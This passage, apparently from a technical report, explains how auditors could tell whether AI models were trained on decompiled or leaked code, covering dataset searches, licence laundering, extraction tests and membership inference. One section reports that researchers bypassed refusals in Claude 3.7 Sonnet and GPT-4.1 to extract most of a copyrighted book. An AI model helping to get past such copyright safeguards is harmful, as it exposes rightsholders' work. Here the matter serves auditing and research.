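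The EU AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures, so it could see more than the public does (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*). But better summaries would still describe datasets and domains, and the Office has ruled out checks on specific works, so its inquiry is unlikely to settle whether a developer used a particular decompiled program.

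### Trade secrets and scale

Developers have reasonable arguments for keeping the summaries short. They compete partly on how they choose and mix data, and a detailed list would help rivals copy a model. The European Commission accepted much of this argument, so it asks only for broad size ranges and lets developers keep the exact mixture secret. It also asks for less detail about licensed data, because the rightsholders have already signed a contract.

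A complete list would also be enormous. A training set of 10 trillion tokens, at an average of 1,000 tokens per document, contains 10 billion documents. The developer wouldn't know who owned many of them, and few members of the public could use the list.

Developers also have a self-interested reason to keep their summaries brief, since a detailed one could help someone sue them. Orr argues that copyright lawsuits have encouraged secrecy about training data. The Law Society of Ireland warns that the disclosures the EU requires could expose developers to claims outside the EU.

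Critics think the Commission conceded too much. Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed its own template, wanted precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it complains that the Commission settled for broad ranges, and in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, that major developers weren't meeting even this weaker standard. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) points out that small teams have published good summaries, so well-funded companies should be able to do the same.

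That comparison is fair in terms of effort, but the Apertus team had few secrets to protect because it trained on public datasets and wanted others to reproduce its work. A full account would do more harm to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have private suppliers and competitors.

Orr wants developers to explain why they chose their data, so more detail about a dataset's contents might not satisfy every critic. The explanation would matter for decompiled code, because deliberately collecting decompiled games is different from running a crawler that picks up a mislabelled copy. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) uses nutrition labels to show how hard disclosure rules are to enforce, and argues that some of the problems need better institutions as well as better technology.

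Trade secrecy and scale are good reasons not to publish billions of records, but much weaker reasons not to keep them. At 500 bytes each, 10 billion records would take up about 5 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. A developer could let an independent auditor look for a particular program and report only the result, which would reveal very little about the rest of its data. The auditor would need to search the training text as well as the records, since a re-uploaded copy like `open-billing` could have an ordinary record.

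## Searching a training set for a particular program

Suppose an AI developer gives an auditor full access to its training set, including purchased repositories, coding sessions, synthetic files and the logs of earlier training runs. The auditor wants to know whether the billing program is among the billions of files. Someone may have decompiled it, renamed everything, changed the layout or translated it into another language. Strict searches are fast and their matches are rarely wrong, but they miss edited copies. Looser searches find more of the edited copies, but also many unrelated files.

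The billing company can supply the program's source code and binary for the search. The auditor should also run the binary through Ghidra and other common decompilers and search for their output, because a decompiled file in the training set will probably look more like that output than like the source. If volunteers have published a decompilation of the program, the auditor should search for their files as well.

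### Exact hashes

The quickest search compares the hash of every training file with the hashes of the reference files. It finds unedited copies of leaked source or of a published decompilation, and false matches are practically impossible. But changing a file's indentation from four spaces to two is enough to prevent a match (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements*, 2024).

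The developer's own clean-up can also change a file's hash. *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that started with about 192 million public GitHub repositories and ended with 3.98 billion files. It rewrote licence text, personal information and passwords in some of those files.

Stripping comments and spacing from both files before hashing solves some of these problems. *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code* (Popescu, 2025) uses this method for a dataset called The Heap. Hashing each function separately would also catch one pasted into another file.

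Normalising and hashing functions doesn't help much with decompiled code. *Behavioral Containment* (Yang, Luo and Li, 2026) tested VUDDY, a tool that does both to whole functions, on source code and Ghidra's output from the same programs. VUDDY matched none of the functions.

### Strings and constants

Messages and numbers in source code usually survive compilation, so the auditor can search for a message such as `late fee capped`. An index makes this search fast even in a huge training set. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) indexed 4.6 trillion tokens by sorting every position in the text alphabetically by what follows it. The index fits on 40 terabytes of solid-state storage attached to one cloud machine.

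Rare strings are much more useful for identifying a program than common ones like "out of memory", which appears in many programs. *Recall-Oriented Precise Binary-to-Source Function Matching* warns that many libraries contain the same strings. Yang and colleagues deal with this by giving rare features more weight. In one of their examples, a return statement has a weight of 1.00 and a call to a particular XML function has a weight of 7.07.

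Searching for 14 and 25000 alone is useless, but a file that also contains the calculation `15 / 1000` and the log message is worth inspecting. The auditor should convert numbers to a common form before searching, since a decompiler may turn the C expression `~8` into `0xfffffff7`.

Searching for a program's distinctive messages and numbers is probably the best method that takes little compute for finding decompiled code that someone has tidied or translated, because people and AI models usually keep messages and numbers unchanged. It misses functions that contain nothing distinctive, and programs that keep their messages in separate language files. It can also flag an independent rewrite if the programmer copied a message from the screen.

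### Near-duplicates

Developers already search for near-duplicates to remove repeated files from their data. The usual method, which the textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* explains, splits each file into short overlapping runs of characters or words. It then measures how many runs two files share. This is their Jaccard similarity, `s`:

```
s = runs found in both files / runs found in either file
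```

Identical files score 1, and files with nothing in common score 0. Comparing every pair of files this way would take far too long, so developers use MinHash, a shortcut that works as follows:

1. Apply a hash function to every run in a file and keep only the smallest result. The chance that two files have the same smallest result is equal to `s`.
2. Repeat this with other hash functions, for example 100 in total, to give each file a list of 100 numbers.
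3. Divide the list into `b` bands of `r` numbers each, for example 20 bands of 5.
4. Flag two files as a possible match if all the numbers in at least one band agree.

All `r` numbers in a particular band agree with probability `s^r`, so the chance of flagging the pair is:

```
P(flagged) = 1 - (1 - s^r)^b
```

With 20 bands of 5, the method flags a pair at `s` = 0.8 with 99.96% probability, but a pair at `s` = 0.3 only about 5% of the time. Because it skips most comparisons, it misses some similar items (Leskovec, 2025, Stanford lecture slides).

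Real pipelines vary. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses 14 bands of 8 and then discards any flagged pair whose estimated similarity is below 0.8. *Zyda* (2024) also tried a looser search, with 32 bands of 4 and a threshold of 0.4. The formula gives these chances of flagging a pair:

| Similarity | 14 bands of 8 | 20 bands of 5 | 32 bands of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09% | 4.7% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 47% | 87% |
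| 0.7 | 56% | 97.5% | 99.98% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |

Decompiled code tends to have an `s` near the lowest values in this table, or lower, because every new name changes all the runs that contain it. For example, `late_fee` and its tidied version, `calculate_penalty`, each have 64 different runs of three names, numbers or symbols, such as `return 0 ;`, if comments are left out and the log message counts as one item. They share only 10 of the 118 different runs in total, so `s` is about 0.08. With 20 bands of 5, the chance of flagging this pair is about 1 in 11,000.

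More hash functions wouldn't necessarily help. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) used 9,000 of them, but in groups of 20, to reliably catch pairs with a similarity of 0.8. With those settings, a pair with a similarity of 0.3 has about a 1 in 60 million chance of matching.

Removing the names works much better. If the auditor fills in the values of `GRACE_DAYS` and `MAX_FEE` and replaces every name in both functions with the same placeholder, the functions share 48 of 70 runs. That raises `s` to 0.69 and the chance of flagging the pair to 96%. But `late_fee` is short and the compiler hardly changed it. In heavily optimised code, the statements differ as well as the names. Removing the names also makes many unrelated functions look alike.

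Comparing whole files can also hide a copied function. If someone pastes `late_fee`, which has 64 runs, into a file with 6,400, the Jaccard similarity is only about 0.01. The auditor should instead measure containment, the share of the function's runs that appear in the file, which would be 100%.

Plagiarism checkers for student code detect partial copies by keeping a selection of hashes from each file as fingerprints, a method called Winnowing. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) found that Winnowing still works well but gets slower in proportion to the amount of data. The researchers first used a small AI model to pick 100 likely sources, then ranked those by their fingerprints.

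Gurioli and colleagues tested this on 100,000 snippets, using fragments of about six lines. Their score is 100% if the true source always ranks first and 50% if it always ranks second. The combined method scored 89.6%, compared with 84.2% for Winnowing alone. They altered only half of the fragments, and only by changing some of the frequently used words. Decompilation changes nearly every local name and many statements, so both methods would probably do much worse on decompiled code.

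A developer's existing near-duplicate results are therefore of limited use to an auditor. Tu and colleagues also compared only files with the same extension, so their search could not have linked a C file to its Python translation.

### Program structure

Some tools compare what functions do and ignore how they are written. SBIND, built by Yang and colleagues, traces routes through a function from its start to each exit. It reduces each route to a list of simple operations, so `inv->due_day` and `*(int *)(param_1 + 4)` both become "read from memory". It then checks whether the binary function contains the source function's operations in the same order, allowing for extra ones.

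SBIND was tested on 122 small open-source programs, compiled for four types of processor with two compilers and two optimisation settings. With function names removed from the binaries, it ranked the correct function first in 77.87% of 32,008 searches. SBridge, the best earlier tool, did so in 45.69%.

An auditor shouldn't expect a result close to 77.87% when searching a training set. Each search in this test covered only one binary's functions, which usually included the correct one. A training set contains billions of functions and may not include it. SBIND also relies partly on the names of library functions. In one example from an XML library, the correct function ranked first out of 2,330 but fell to fourth when the researchers hid the names of the library's own functions.

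For larger collections, researchers use an AI model to turn each function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and look for functions with similar embeddings. *BinaryAI* (2024) searched this way for the source of 23,529 binary functions and ranked the correct one first only 22.73% of the time. One reason is inlining, which merges several source functions into one binary function.

Taking neighbouring functions into account raised *BinaryAI*'s result to 54.70%. Compilers tend to keep functions from the same source file close together, so if the functions on either side of an unknown one match a particular file, the unknown one probably came from that file too. *Recall-Oriented Precise Binary-to-Source Function Matching* gives an example in which the correct source ranked 20th, outside the ten candidates considered. The neighbours' matches identified the right file, and an AI model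 then picked the right function.

Even a low success rate may be enough for an audit, because the auditor only needs to find the program, not every function in it. If the billing program has 1,000 functions, a search that finds 20% of them still produces 200 matches. If most of those point to `open-billing`, the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. The auditor must first exclude open-source libraries, because unrelated programs that use the same compression library also share its functions.

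### Compiling a suspect file

Once these searches have produced a shortlist, the auditor can compile each suspect file and compare the result with the program's binary. This is manageable for a few hundred files but would be impractical for billions. The billing company should know which compiler and settings it used, so the auditor doesn't have to guess them, as volunteers do in matching decompilation. The comparison has to ignore memory addresses, which change whenever another part of the program grows or shrinks.

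If a long function in the training set compiles to the same instructions as one in the program, it almost certainly came from that program or from a source they share. A match on a short function is weak evidence, because thousands of programs contain the same three-line function that returns a stored value. The test also can't distinguish decompiled code from leaked source code, since both can compile to the same instructions.

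A failed comparison doesn't prove that a file came from somewhere else. Raw decompiler output often won't compile, and a file copied without the rest of its project may lack definitions it needs. A tidied version can work correctly without matching the original program's instructions, and a Python translation can't match them at all. The file might also come from an older release, so the company should supply every version it has sold.

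When there is no exact match, an auditor can still measure how similar the two binaries are with a tool such as BinDiff, as Intezer did with its rebuilt backdoor. The auditor would then have to judge how much similarity an independent rewrite could plausibly produce.

### Signs of decompiler output

An auditor might want to find every decompiled program in a training set, not just one. Raw decompiler output is easy to recognise by its placeholder names, such as `FUN_00401000`. Ghidra also produces labels such as `LAB_0013a2d2`, with `goto` statements that jump to them, and sometimes puts an assignment and a test in one condition, separated by a comma. Programmers rarely write code like this. Some decompilers also add a comment naming the tool at the top of the file.

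Many of these files would be harmless. Researchers decompile open-source programs to make training data, and malware analysts publish decompiled code. The auditor would still have to identify the program behind each file and find out who owns it.

Decompiled code is much harder to spot once it has been cleaned up. *DIRE* (2019), a tool that suggests names for decompiled variables, could guess the exact name the programmer chose up to 74.3% of the time. *FidelityGPT* (2025) describes an earlier tool that uses a language model to restore code structure as well as names. To hide the code's origin, the names only need to look normal, as `calculate_penalty` does.

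Ordinary filters may leave a training set with mostly the decompiled code that is hardest to find. Popescu removed files with phrases such as "generated by" in their first five lines, and Tu and colleagues filtered out generated and minified code. Rules like these could catch some raw decompiler output but would usually miss tidied versions of it.

A developer could train a classifier to recognise subtler signs, such as unusual control flow, but even a very accurate one would produce many false alarms in a large training set. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary files, a set of one billion files would produce about a million false alarms. If the set also contains 100,000 decompiled files and the classifier finds 90% of them, only about 8% of the flagged files are decompiled. Checking all the flagged files at one minute each would take one person about nine years of full-time work.

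The problem is even worse in a search for a single program, which might have 500 files. A second test with the same error rate would cut the million false alarms to about 1,000, but only if the two tests' errors were unrelated. In practice, both would often wrongly flag the same files, such as automatically generated parsers, which are full of jumps and meaningless names.

An AI model could do much of the checking, although the auditor would need to measure its error rate. It makes sense to start with strong evidence, such as a rare log message, and to look at whole repositories, since a repository with 300 odd files is easy to classify even though one such file means little.

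### Licence filters

Developers often filter code by licence, but this doesn't show whether the uploader had the right to license the code. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) calls redistributing a copyrighted work under an incorrect licence "license laundering", and describes it as notoriously hard to identify exhaustively.

Katzy and colleagues measured how much wrongly labelled code ends up in training data. They collected code from GitHub repositories with strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the same terms. They found 38 million exact copies of this code among the 514 million code files in six public datasets.

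| Dataset | Code files (millions) | Exact copies of copyleft files |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack | 262.7 | 6.1% |
| RedPajama | 28.8 | 5.5% |
| The Pile | 18.0 | 22.8% |
| CodeParrot | 18.7 | 14.3% |
| GitHub-Code | 115.1 | 4.8% |
| CodeClippy | 71.1 | 11.2% |

The Stack and RedPajama were supposed to contain only permissively licensed code, but they had a higher share of files matching those in copyleft projects than GitHub-Code, which didn't filter by license. A match doesn't prove a violation, because the copyleft project may have copied the file from a permissively licensed one.

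Katzy and colleagues also examined 171 million comments at the tops of files. About 16 million mentioned a copyleft licence, and another 11 million seemed to discourage copying. One of these comments, in RedPajama, described the code as "proprietary and confidential". The 11 million figure is probably too high, because one of the search phrases, "following conditions are met", also appears in the BSD licence, which allows copying. Comments like these could help an auditor find leaked source code, but not decompiled code.

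Popescu added a near-duplicate search and found many more copies. He collected 7.8 million copyleft Java files. About 3 million remained after he removed automatically generated files and exact duplicates. Around 900,000 of those were also in The Stack v2, a newer dataset meant to exclude copyleft code. Another 800,000 had near-duplicates there, at a threshold of 0.7. Hashes alone would have missed almost half of the matches, although some near-duplicates may only share boilerplate.

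Tracing a file's history can reveal that a dataset lists the wrong licence for it. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) looked up the 583 million files of The Stack v2 in World of Code, an archive of nearly all public version histories. It found that 15.5% of the files had appeared in more than one project. For two-thirds of those, the earliest project was not the one the dataset named. About 2.9 million files first appeared under a restrictive licence, although the dataset listed them as permissive or unlicensed.

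This method could help with `fees.c`. If the second user copied the file unchanged from the customer's repository, World of Code might lead the auditor back to the customer's upload and the note about decompilation. But the method can only find the first public copy. The billing company never published its source, so if the customer's note were missing, the customer would look like the original author. Jahanshahi and Mockus acknowledge that they can't always identify the origin of code that comes from outside open source.

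More recent audits found that licence documentation is often incomplete. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked Hugging Face datasets that carried a permissive label and were used in real applications, and found that 96.5% lacked the full licence text. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced chains from datasets through models to applications, and found that 62.3% included at least one item with an unknown licence.

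Better licence documentation wouldn't keep decompiled programs out of a training set, though. `open-billing` could contain the complete MIT licence and a copyright notice in the uploader's name, and pass every check that Jewitt and colleagues made. A list of known decompilation projects would be more useful than a licence filter, especially if the developer also searched for edited copies of those projects. None of these studies looked for decompiled code, so they don't show how common it is in training data.

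### Tracing a model's output

An auditor can also start from a model's output and search the training set for its source. OLMoTrace does this for the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models. It searches 3.2 billion documents from every stage of training and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. It finds passages in the output that appear word for word in the data, keeps the ones with the rarest words, and shows the documents that contain them.

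OLMoTrace is less suitable for code than for prose. Liu and colleagues limit each match to a single line, so a copied 20-line function would show up as separate fragments, many of them common in other code. Renaming breaks the matches up further. When Gurioli and colleagues tested OLMoTrace on six-line fragments with some names changed, it scored 44.3%, about half the score of their own method.

A match between a model's output and a training document doesn't prove that the model learned the passage from that document. The same line may appear in thousands of files, or the model may have produced it without copying. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matching documents as the cause of a model's answer.

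The method works only for someone with the full training data. OpenAI or Anthropic could build such an index for their own models and let an auditor use it. Outsiders can search only public collections such as The Stack v2, where finding `fees.c` would show that a developer could easily have obtained it. To learn whether a closed model trained on the file, they would have to test the model itself.

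## Testing whether a finished model reproduces particular code

The most direct way to test a finished model is to give it the beginning of a file and see whether it writes the rest. If the continuation matches, and is too long and unusual to be a lucky guess, the model has memorised that file or a close copy of it. This method, which researchers call extraction, requires no access to the training set, so the owner of a program can try it on any model that accepts prompts.

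### How the test works

The usual test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the suspect file and compares the next 50 tokens it writes with the real ones, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). Fifty tokens is about five lines of code, so an auditor would repeat the test at many points in a program.

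Requiring an exact match would miss some memorised text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that a memorised passage can be a very close variant of the original, for example with a semicolon in place of a comma. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore also ran a version of the test that allows up to five token edits (*Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, 2026).

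Code can change much more than that and still do the same thing. Meeus and colleagues ran the functions written by the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 and found that comparing text would have missed 92.2% of those that behaved like the originals. Of the functions that matched in wording, 66.9% did not behave the same, often because the shared text was boilerplate or comments. An auditor should therefore compare both wording and behavior.

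Checking behaviour is slow, as an AI agent needed about two minutes for each Python function and five for each Rust function. Asking an AI model to judge whether two functions do the same thing is cheaper. The best judge found 68% of the true matches while wrongly flagging 1% of the other functions. At the same false-positive rate, text comparison found 26% to 29% of the true matches.

### The probability of extraction

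Models usually pick each token at random from a weighted list of options, so the same prompt can produce different continuations. If one attempt succeeds with probability `q`, then `n` independent attempts succeed at least once with this probability:

```
P(at least one success) = 1 - (1 - q)^n
```

With `q` = 0.001, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 3,000 have a 95% chance.

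`q` is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each correct token in turn. If it gives every token in a 50-token passage a probability of 99%, it will produce the whole passage about 60% of the time. At 90% per token, that falls to 0.5%. Long passages are therefore hard to extract even from a model that predicts each token well.

Many studies have the model choose the most likely token at every step instead of sampling, which can miss text the model is able to reproduce. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The model Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens of a continuation right, but the correct 37th token was its second choice, so it chose a different one and never returned to the original text. With random sampling, the same model would produce the full passage 16.2% of the time, so a user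 would need about six attempts on average.

A developer can calculate `q`, the probability that one attempt reproduces the code, from the model's token probabilities without generating any text. Outsiders often can't see those probabilities, so they have to run many attempts and count the successes. If 1,000 attempts all fail, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that `q` is below about 0.3%.

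### What makes memorisation more likely

A model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data. The Python functions that OLMo 3 reproduced nearly word for word had an average of 4.76 near-duplicates in the data Meeus and colleagues searched, compared with 0.22 for functions it reproduced in neither wording nor behaviour. A model is therefore much more likely to reproduce code from a decompiled game that dozens of people have copied than from a billing program that one customer uploaded.

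Larger models also memorise more. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained four models on the same web pages. The smallest, with about 350 million parameters, could complete the openings of 76,648 documents word for word, and the largest, with 2.8 billion, 175,813. In Meeus and colleagues' tests of code, the 32-billion-parameter model reproduced the behaviour but not the wording of 20% to 70% more functions than the 7-billion-parameter model did. Today's frontier models are probably much larger than these models, although their developers may do more to prevent memorisation.

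*Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) explains that models may reproduce training text when the prompt closely matches the original context. A longer prompt usually helps because it narrows down which text the model should continue. Hayes and colleagues mention earlier tests with prompts of 50 to 500 tokens. For code, the auditor should include in the prompt whatever came earlier in the file, such as the imports and the previous function.

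The programming language may also affect how often a model reproduces code. The larger version of OLMo 3 reproduced the behaviour but not the wording of 3.4% of C and Rust functions, about twice the rate for Java and Go. This may be relevant to decompiled code, which is usually in C, but the difference could come from the particular files in each language's dataset.

### Extraction from commercial models

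Even before the *Doe v. GitHub* lawsuit, users complained that GitHub Copilot repeated its training data. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2023) mentions a case where Copilot reproduced a function for quickly calculating an inverse square root and named the wrong author and licence. The function is famous among programmers and appears all over the web, so it was easy to memorise.

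More recent models still do this. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test using 500 bug-fixing tasks from public Python projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. In some cases, each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task.

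The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest memorisation. OpenAI told GPT-5.2 that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", and the model wrote the correct two-line fix, which returns early if the username or password is missing. A good programmer might have guessed that fix. Gemini 3 Flash produced the correct change to a text pattern when given only a task's ID number, which is very hard to explain without memorisation because the number gives no hint of the bug.

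Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a two-line comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. This is good evidence that it had trained on Astropy's code. But the fix deleted those four lines, so the model could have learned them from any earlier copy of the library without training on the fix.

In the same investigation, no model reproduced a complete fix from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, but that recommendation is out of date because OpenAI has since examined the benchmark more closely.

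Much longer extraction is possible. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that nearly matched the original. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

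| Model | Share of the book extracted | Cost of the continuation requests | Plain request enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | Yes |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | No |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to bypass their safeguards. They used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a fair ranking.

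It may therefore be possible to recover a whole decompiled program from a commercial model, but this is unlikely for most programs. The researchers mostly chose books that another model had already memorised well, and most of their attempts on copyrighted books still recovered 10% or less. The text that didn't match often had the book's plot and character names, much as OLMo 3 reproduced the rules of the city function in different code.

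### How to read a hit

A match is weak evidence that a model trained on the code if the model could have produced it another way. The simplest case is a prompt that contains the code. When Cooper and colleagues gave a model passages and asked it to repeat them, it did so equally well whether or not the passages were in its training data. A coding agent with internet access could also look the file up, so the auditor should turn off its tools.

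Much code is also predictable. Almost any model given the first half of `late_fee` will write `if (days <= 0) return 0;`. Interfaces are even more predictable, because a function that answers a standard network request must use the names and field order the standard prescribes. Licence notices, import lists and automatically generated code produce long matches that are worthless as evidence.

A model can also piece a text together from similar ones. Liu and colleagues tested this by removing every text that a model could complete from its training data and then training a new model from scratch:

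1. They trained a model on 33.6 billion tokens of web pages.
2. They found the 50-token passages that it could complete exactly from the first 25 tokens.
3. They deleted those passages from the data and trained a second model on the rest.
4. They tested the second model on the deleted passages.

The second model still completed about 40% of the passages. Many of these followed a template. For example, a genealogy site repeats "Where did the Irish McSweeney family come from?" with other surnames. Liu and colleagues looked up a few of the passages and found near-duplicates of each still in the data. When they instead deleted anything that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%. The remaining completions were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

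In another experiment, the researchers created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each of several short texts that were newer than the models. Even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce one of the texts exactly after training on versions in which about half the tokens had been randomly replaced. Different people's decompilations of the same game are a bit like those damaged versions, so a model might write a function that matches one volunteer's file after training only on other volunteers' files.

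Cooper and colleagues argue that near-duplicates don't make extraction unreliable, because a model trained on them has, for practical purposes, seen the text. They are right if the question is whether the model learned from the billing program in some form. But a hit doesn't disprove a developer's claim that it removed the `open-billing` repository, since the model could have learned the same code from the customer's original upload.

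### Testing code the model cannot have seen

To find out how often a model would match by chance, the auditor should run the same test on comparable code that was not in the model's training data. Cooper and colleagues made a similar comparison using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the training cutoff of OLMo 2, an earlier open model, and 5,000 from after it.

| Length of continuation | Older passages matched | False positive rate, from newer passages |
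|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the short matches could therefore be due to chance, but almost none of the long ones were. The only match among the newer passages was text already in the model's training data.

For the billing program, good controls would be functions that the same company wrote after the model's training cutoff and never released. They should match the suspect functions in language, length and purpose, and the auditor should remove any libraries and standard file headers that the two sets share. If the suspect code has been through a decompiler, the controls should go through the same one.

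The auditor can then give every function a score, such as the value of `q`, and calculate how surprising a suspect function's score is:

```
p = (1 + controls that score at least as high) / (1 + number of controls)
```

If a function scores higher than all 199 controls, `p` is 1/200, or 0.5%. This is the lowest value that 199 controls can give, so stronger evidence requires more controls. If the auditor tested 1,000 functions that the model had never seen, about five would reach this level by chance. Sixty would be hard to explain by chance, particularly if they came from different parts of the program.

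A developer can also check for memorization by making small changes to the prompt. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports how sharply eight models' answers got worse when coding tasks were slightly altered. A model relying on memory should fail suddenly when the familiar wording changes, while one that understands the task should get worse gradually. The models were surprisingly stable on Defects4J and CVEFixes, two public collections of bugs and security fixes that many researchers suspect are in training data.

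This is a weaker test than a comparison with unseen code. As Djiré and colleagues acknowledge, a model can also fail suddenly because it lacks enough information about the subject. And a stable model may still have been trained on the code and learned to use it without relying on the exact wording.

### How to read a miss

A failed extraction is weak evidence that the code was absent from the training data, since Meeus and colleagues could not extract most of the functions they tested. Even memorised text may be too improbable to appear in practice. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, based on how much higher a probability it assigned to those passages than to a newer book by the same author. Only 12.3% of the book would reliably come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some passages that might count as memorised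 were so improbable that, at a thousand attempts a second, extracting one would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

Developers may also have trained the model to memorise less, as the Apertus team did with Goldfish loss, which skips some tokens during training. This should work best for text that appears once. If the data contains several slightly different copies of a decompiled file, the skipped tokens may differ from copy to copy. Liu and colleagues' experiment with damaged texts suggests that the model could then still learn the whole file.

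Memorised code is harder to detect in commercial products. Chat models are trained to answer requests rather than continue text, so the standard test often fails even when the model has memorised the passage. A model may also refuse to reproduce copyrighted text, or a separate filter may block a match after the model has written it. A coding assistant's filter against public code could hide the functions the auditor is looking for.

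Ahmed and colleagues ran into several of these obstacles. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of Harry Potter, but they could reveal more memorised text by starting again from later chapters. It also sometimes refused a request that it later accepted. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty answer with a link to Google's documentation on reciting copyrighted material. An auditor should record refusals and blocked answers separately from wrong continuations. A block may indicate that the model had started to produce matching text, though filters can also make mistakes.

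The developer can avoid most of these problems by testing the model without its filters, preferably a version from before post-training, and by calculating `q` directly. An outside auditor should ask for the same access. Without it, the auditor's result applies only to the product as customers use it.

### Choosing a prompt for decompiled code

Extraction works best when the prompt matches the training text, but an auditor looking for decompiled code doesn't know which version the developer collected. It could be raw decompiler output, a tidied-up version of that output, or the original source. The auditor should test all three, with separate controls for each.

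Only the program's owner can supply a prompt from the original source. If the model continues it with an unusual comment or an internal name from later in the file, the source most likely leaked. If the model fails to continue it, the auditor learns little about whether it was trained on decompiled copies, because the original `late_fee` and its tidied version share so little wording that a model could have memorised one and still fail to continue the other.

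Raw decompiler output is easy to recreate, because running the same version of Ghidra on the same binary with the same settings should produce nearly identical text. Most of that text is weak evidence, since any model trained on Ghidra's output can predict names like `iVar1`. Addresses are much stronger evidence because they depend on the size and order of the surrounding code. In the earlier example, the function that writes the log message is named `FUN_004010a0`, after its address. If the model produces that name when it isn't in the prompt, it has probably trained on a decompilation of that exact release. But the model's developer may have filtered out raw decompiler output, so it would not be surprising if the model failed to produce the name.

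Tidied code is harder to test because each person or AI model tidies it differently. Kohli and colleagues point out that AI models can even change what the code does. If volunteers have published a decompilation, the auditor should copy the prompt exactly from their files and look for names the volunteers invented. If none has been published, the auditor can write one, but should then compare behaviour, constants and log messages and ignore the wording.

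Sensible names alone don't prove that a model has seen a function before, because models can partly recover names even in functions they have never seen. When Asjad scrambled the variable names in the decompiled code, obscuring which value went where, the names the models chose were on average just as good as before. The models seem to have relied on the operations that remained and on what such functions usually look like.

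An auditor could adapt this test by scrambling the names in both the suspect functions and the controls. If the model still gave the suspect functions the odd names a volunteer had chosen, but did no better than usual on the controls, it would probably be recognising the program.

| Prompt | A strong hit | Likely explanation | Value of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | A comment or internal name from later in the file | Leaked source | Very low for decompiled copies |
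| Raw decompiler output | A function address that isn't in the prompt | A raw decompilation of that release | Low, because filters may remove such files |
| Published decompilation | An odd name that a volunteer invented | That project or a copy of it | Low, but higher if many copies existed |
| Auditor's own tidied version | A rare log message together with unusual constants | The program in some form | Very low |

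Suppose the auditor gives a model the opening of the tidied `calculate_penalty`, and the model continues with a daily rate of 1.5% and a cap of 25000. It could have learned both from the company's published terms. If it also writes `late fee capped`, that is stronger evidence, because the message comes from the program itself, although it might also appear in log files that customers have posted online. The auditor would need several such details from different functions to make a convincing case. If none appear, a test based on the model's confidence might still detect memorization too weak for the model to reproduce the code.

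## Statistical tests of whether code was in the training set

Training a model on `fees.c` usually raises the probability it gives each token in the file, even if the rise is too small for the model to reproduce the file. Membership inference is a statistical test for this rise, used to judge whether a text was in a model's training set.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried an early version of these tests on classifiers trained with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, so showing that someone's record was in the training set could reveal that they had been a patient. Code owners would like to use the same method as evidence that a model was trained on their code, but the tests make many mistakes on frontier code models.

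### How to score a file

The simplest score is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text:

```
loss = -(log p1 + log p2 + ... + log pN) / N
```

Here `p1` is the probability that the model gives to the first token, `p2` the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. Suppose a line of code has ten tokens, two of which are unusual names. A model that never trained on the line gives each of the two names a probability of 0.05 and each of the other eight tokens a probability of 0.9, so the loss is 0.68. If training on the line raises the probability of each name to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.41.

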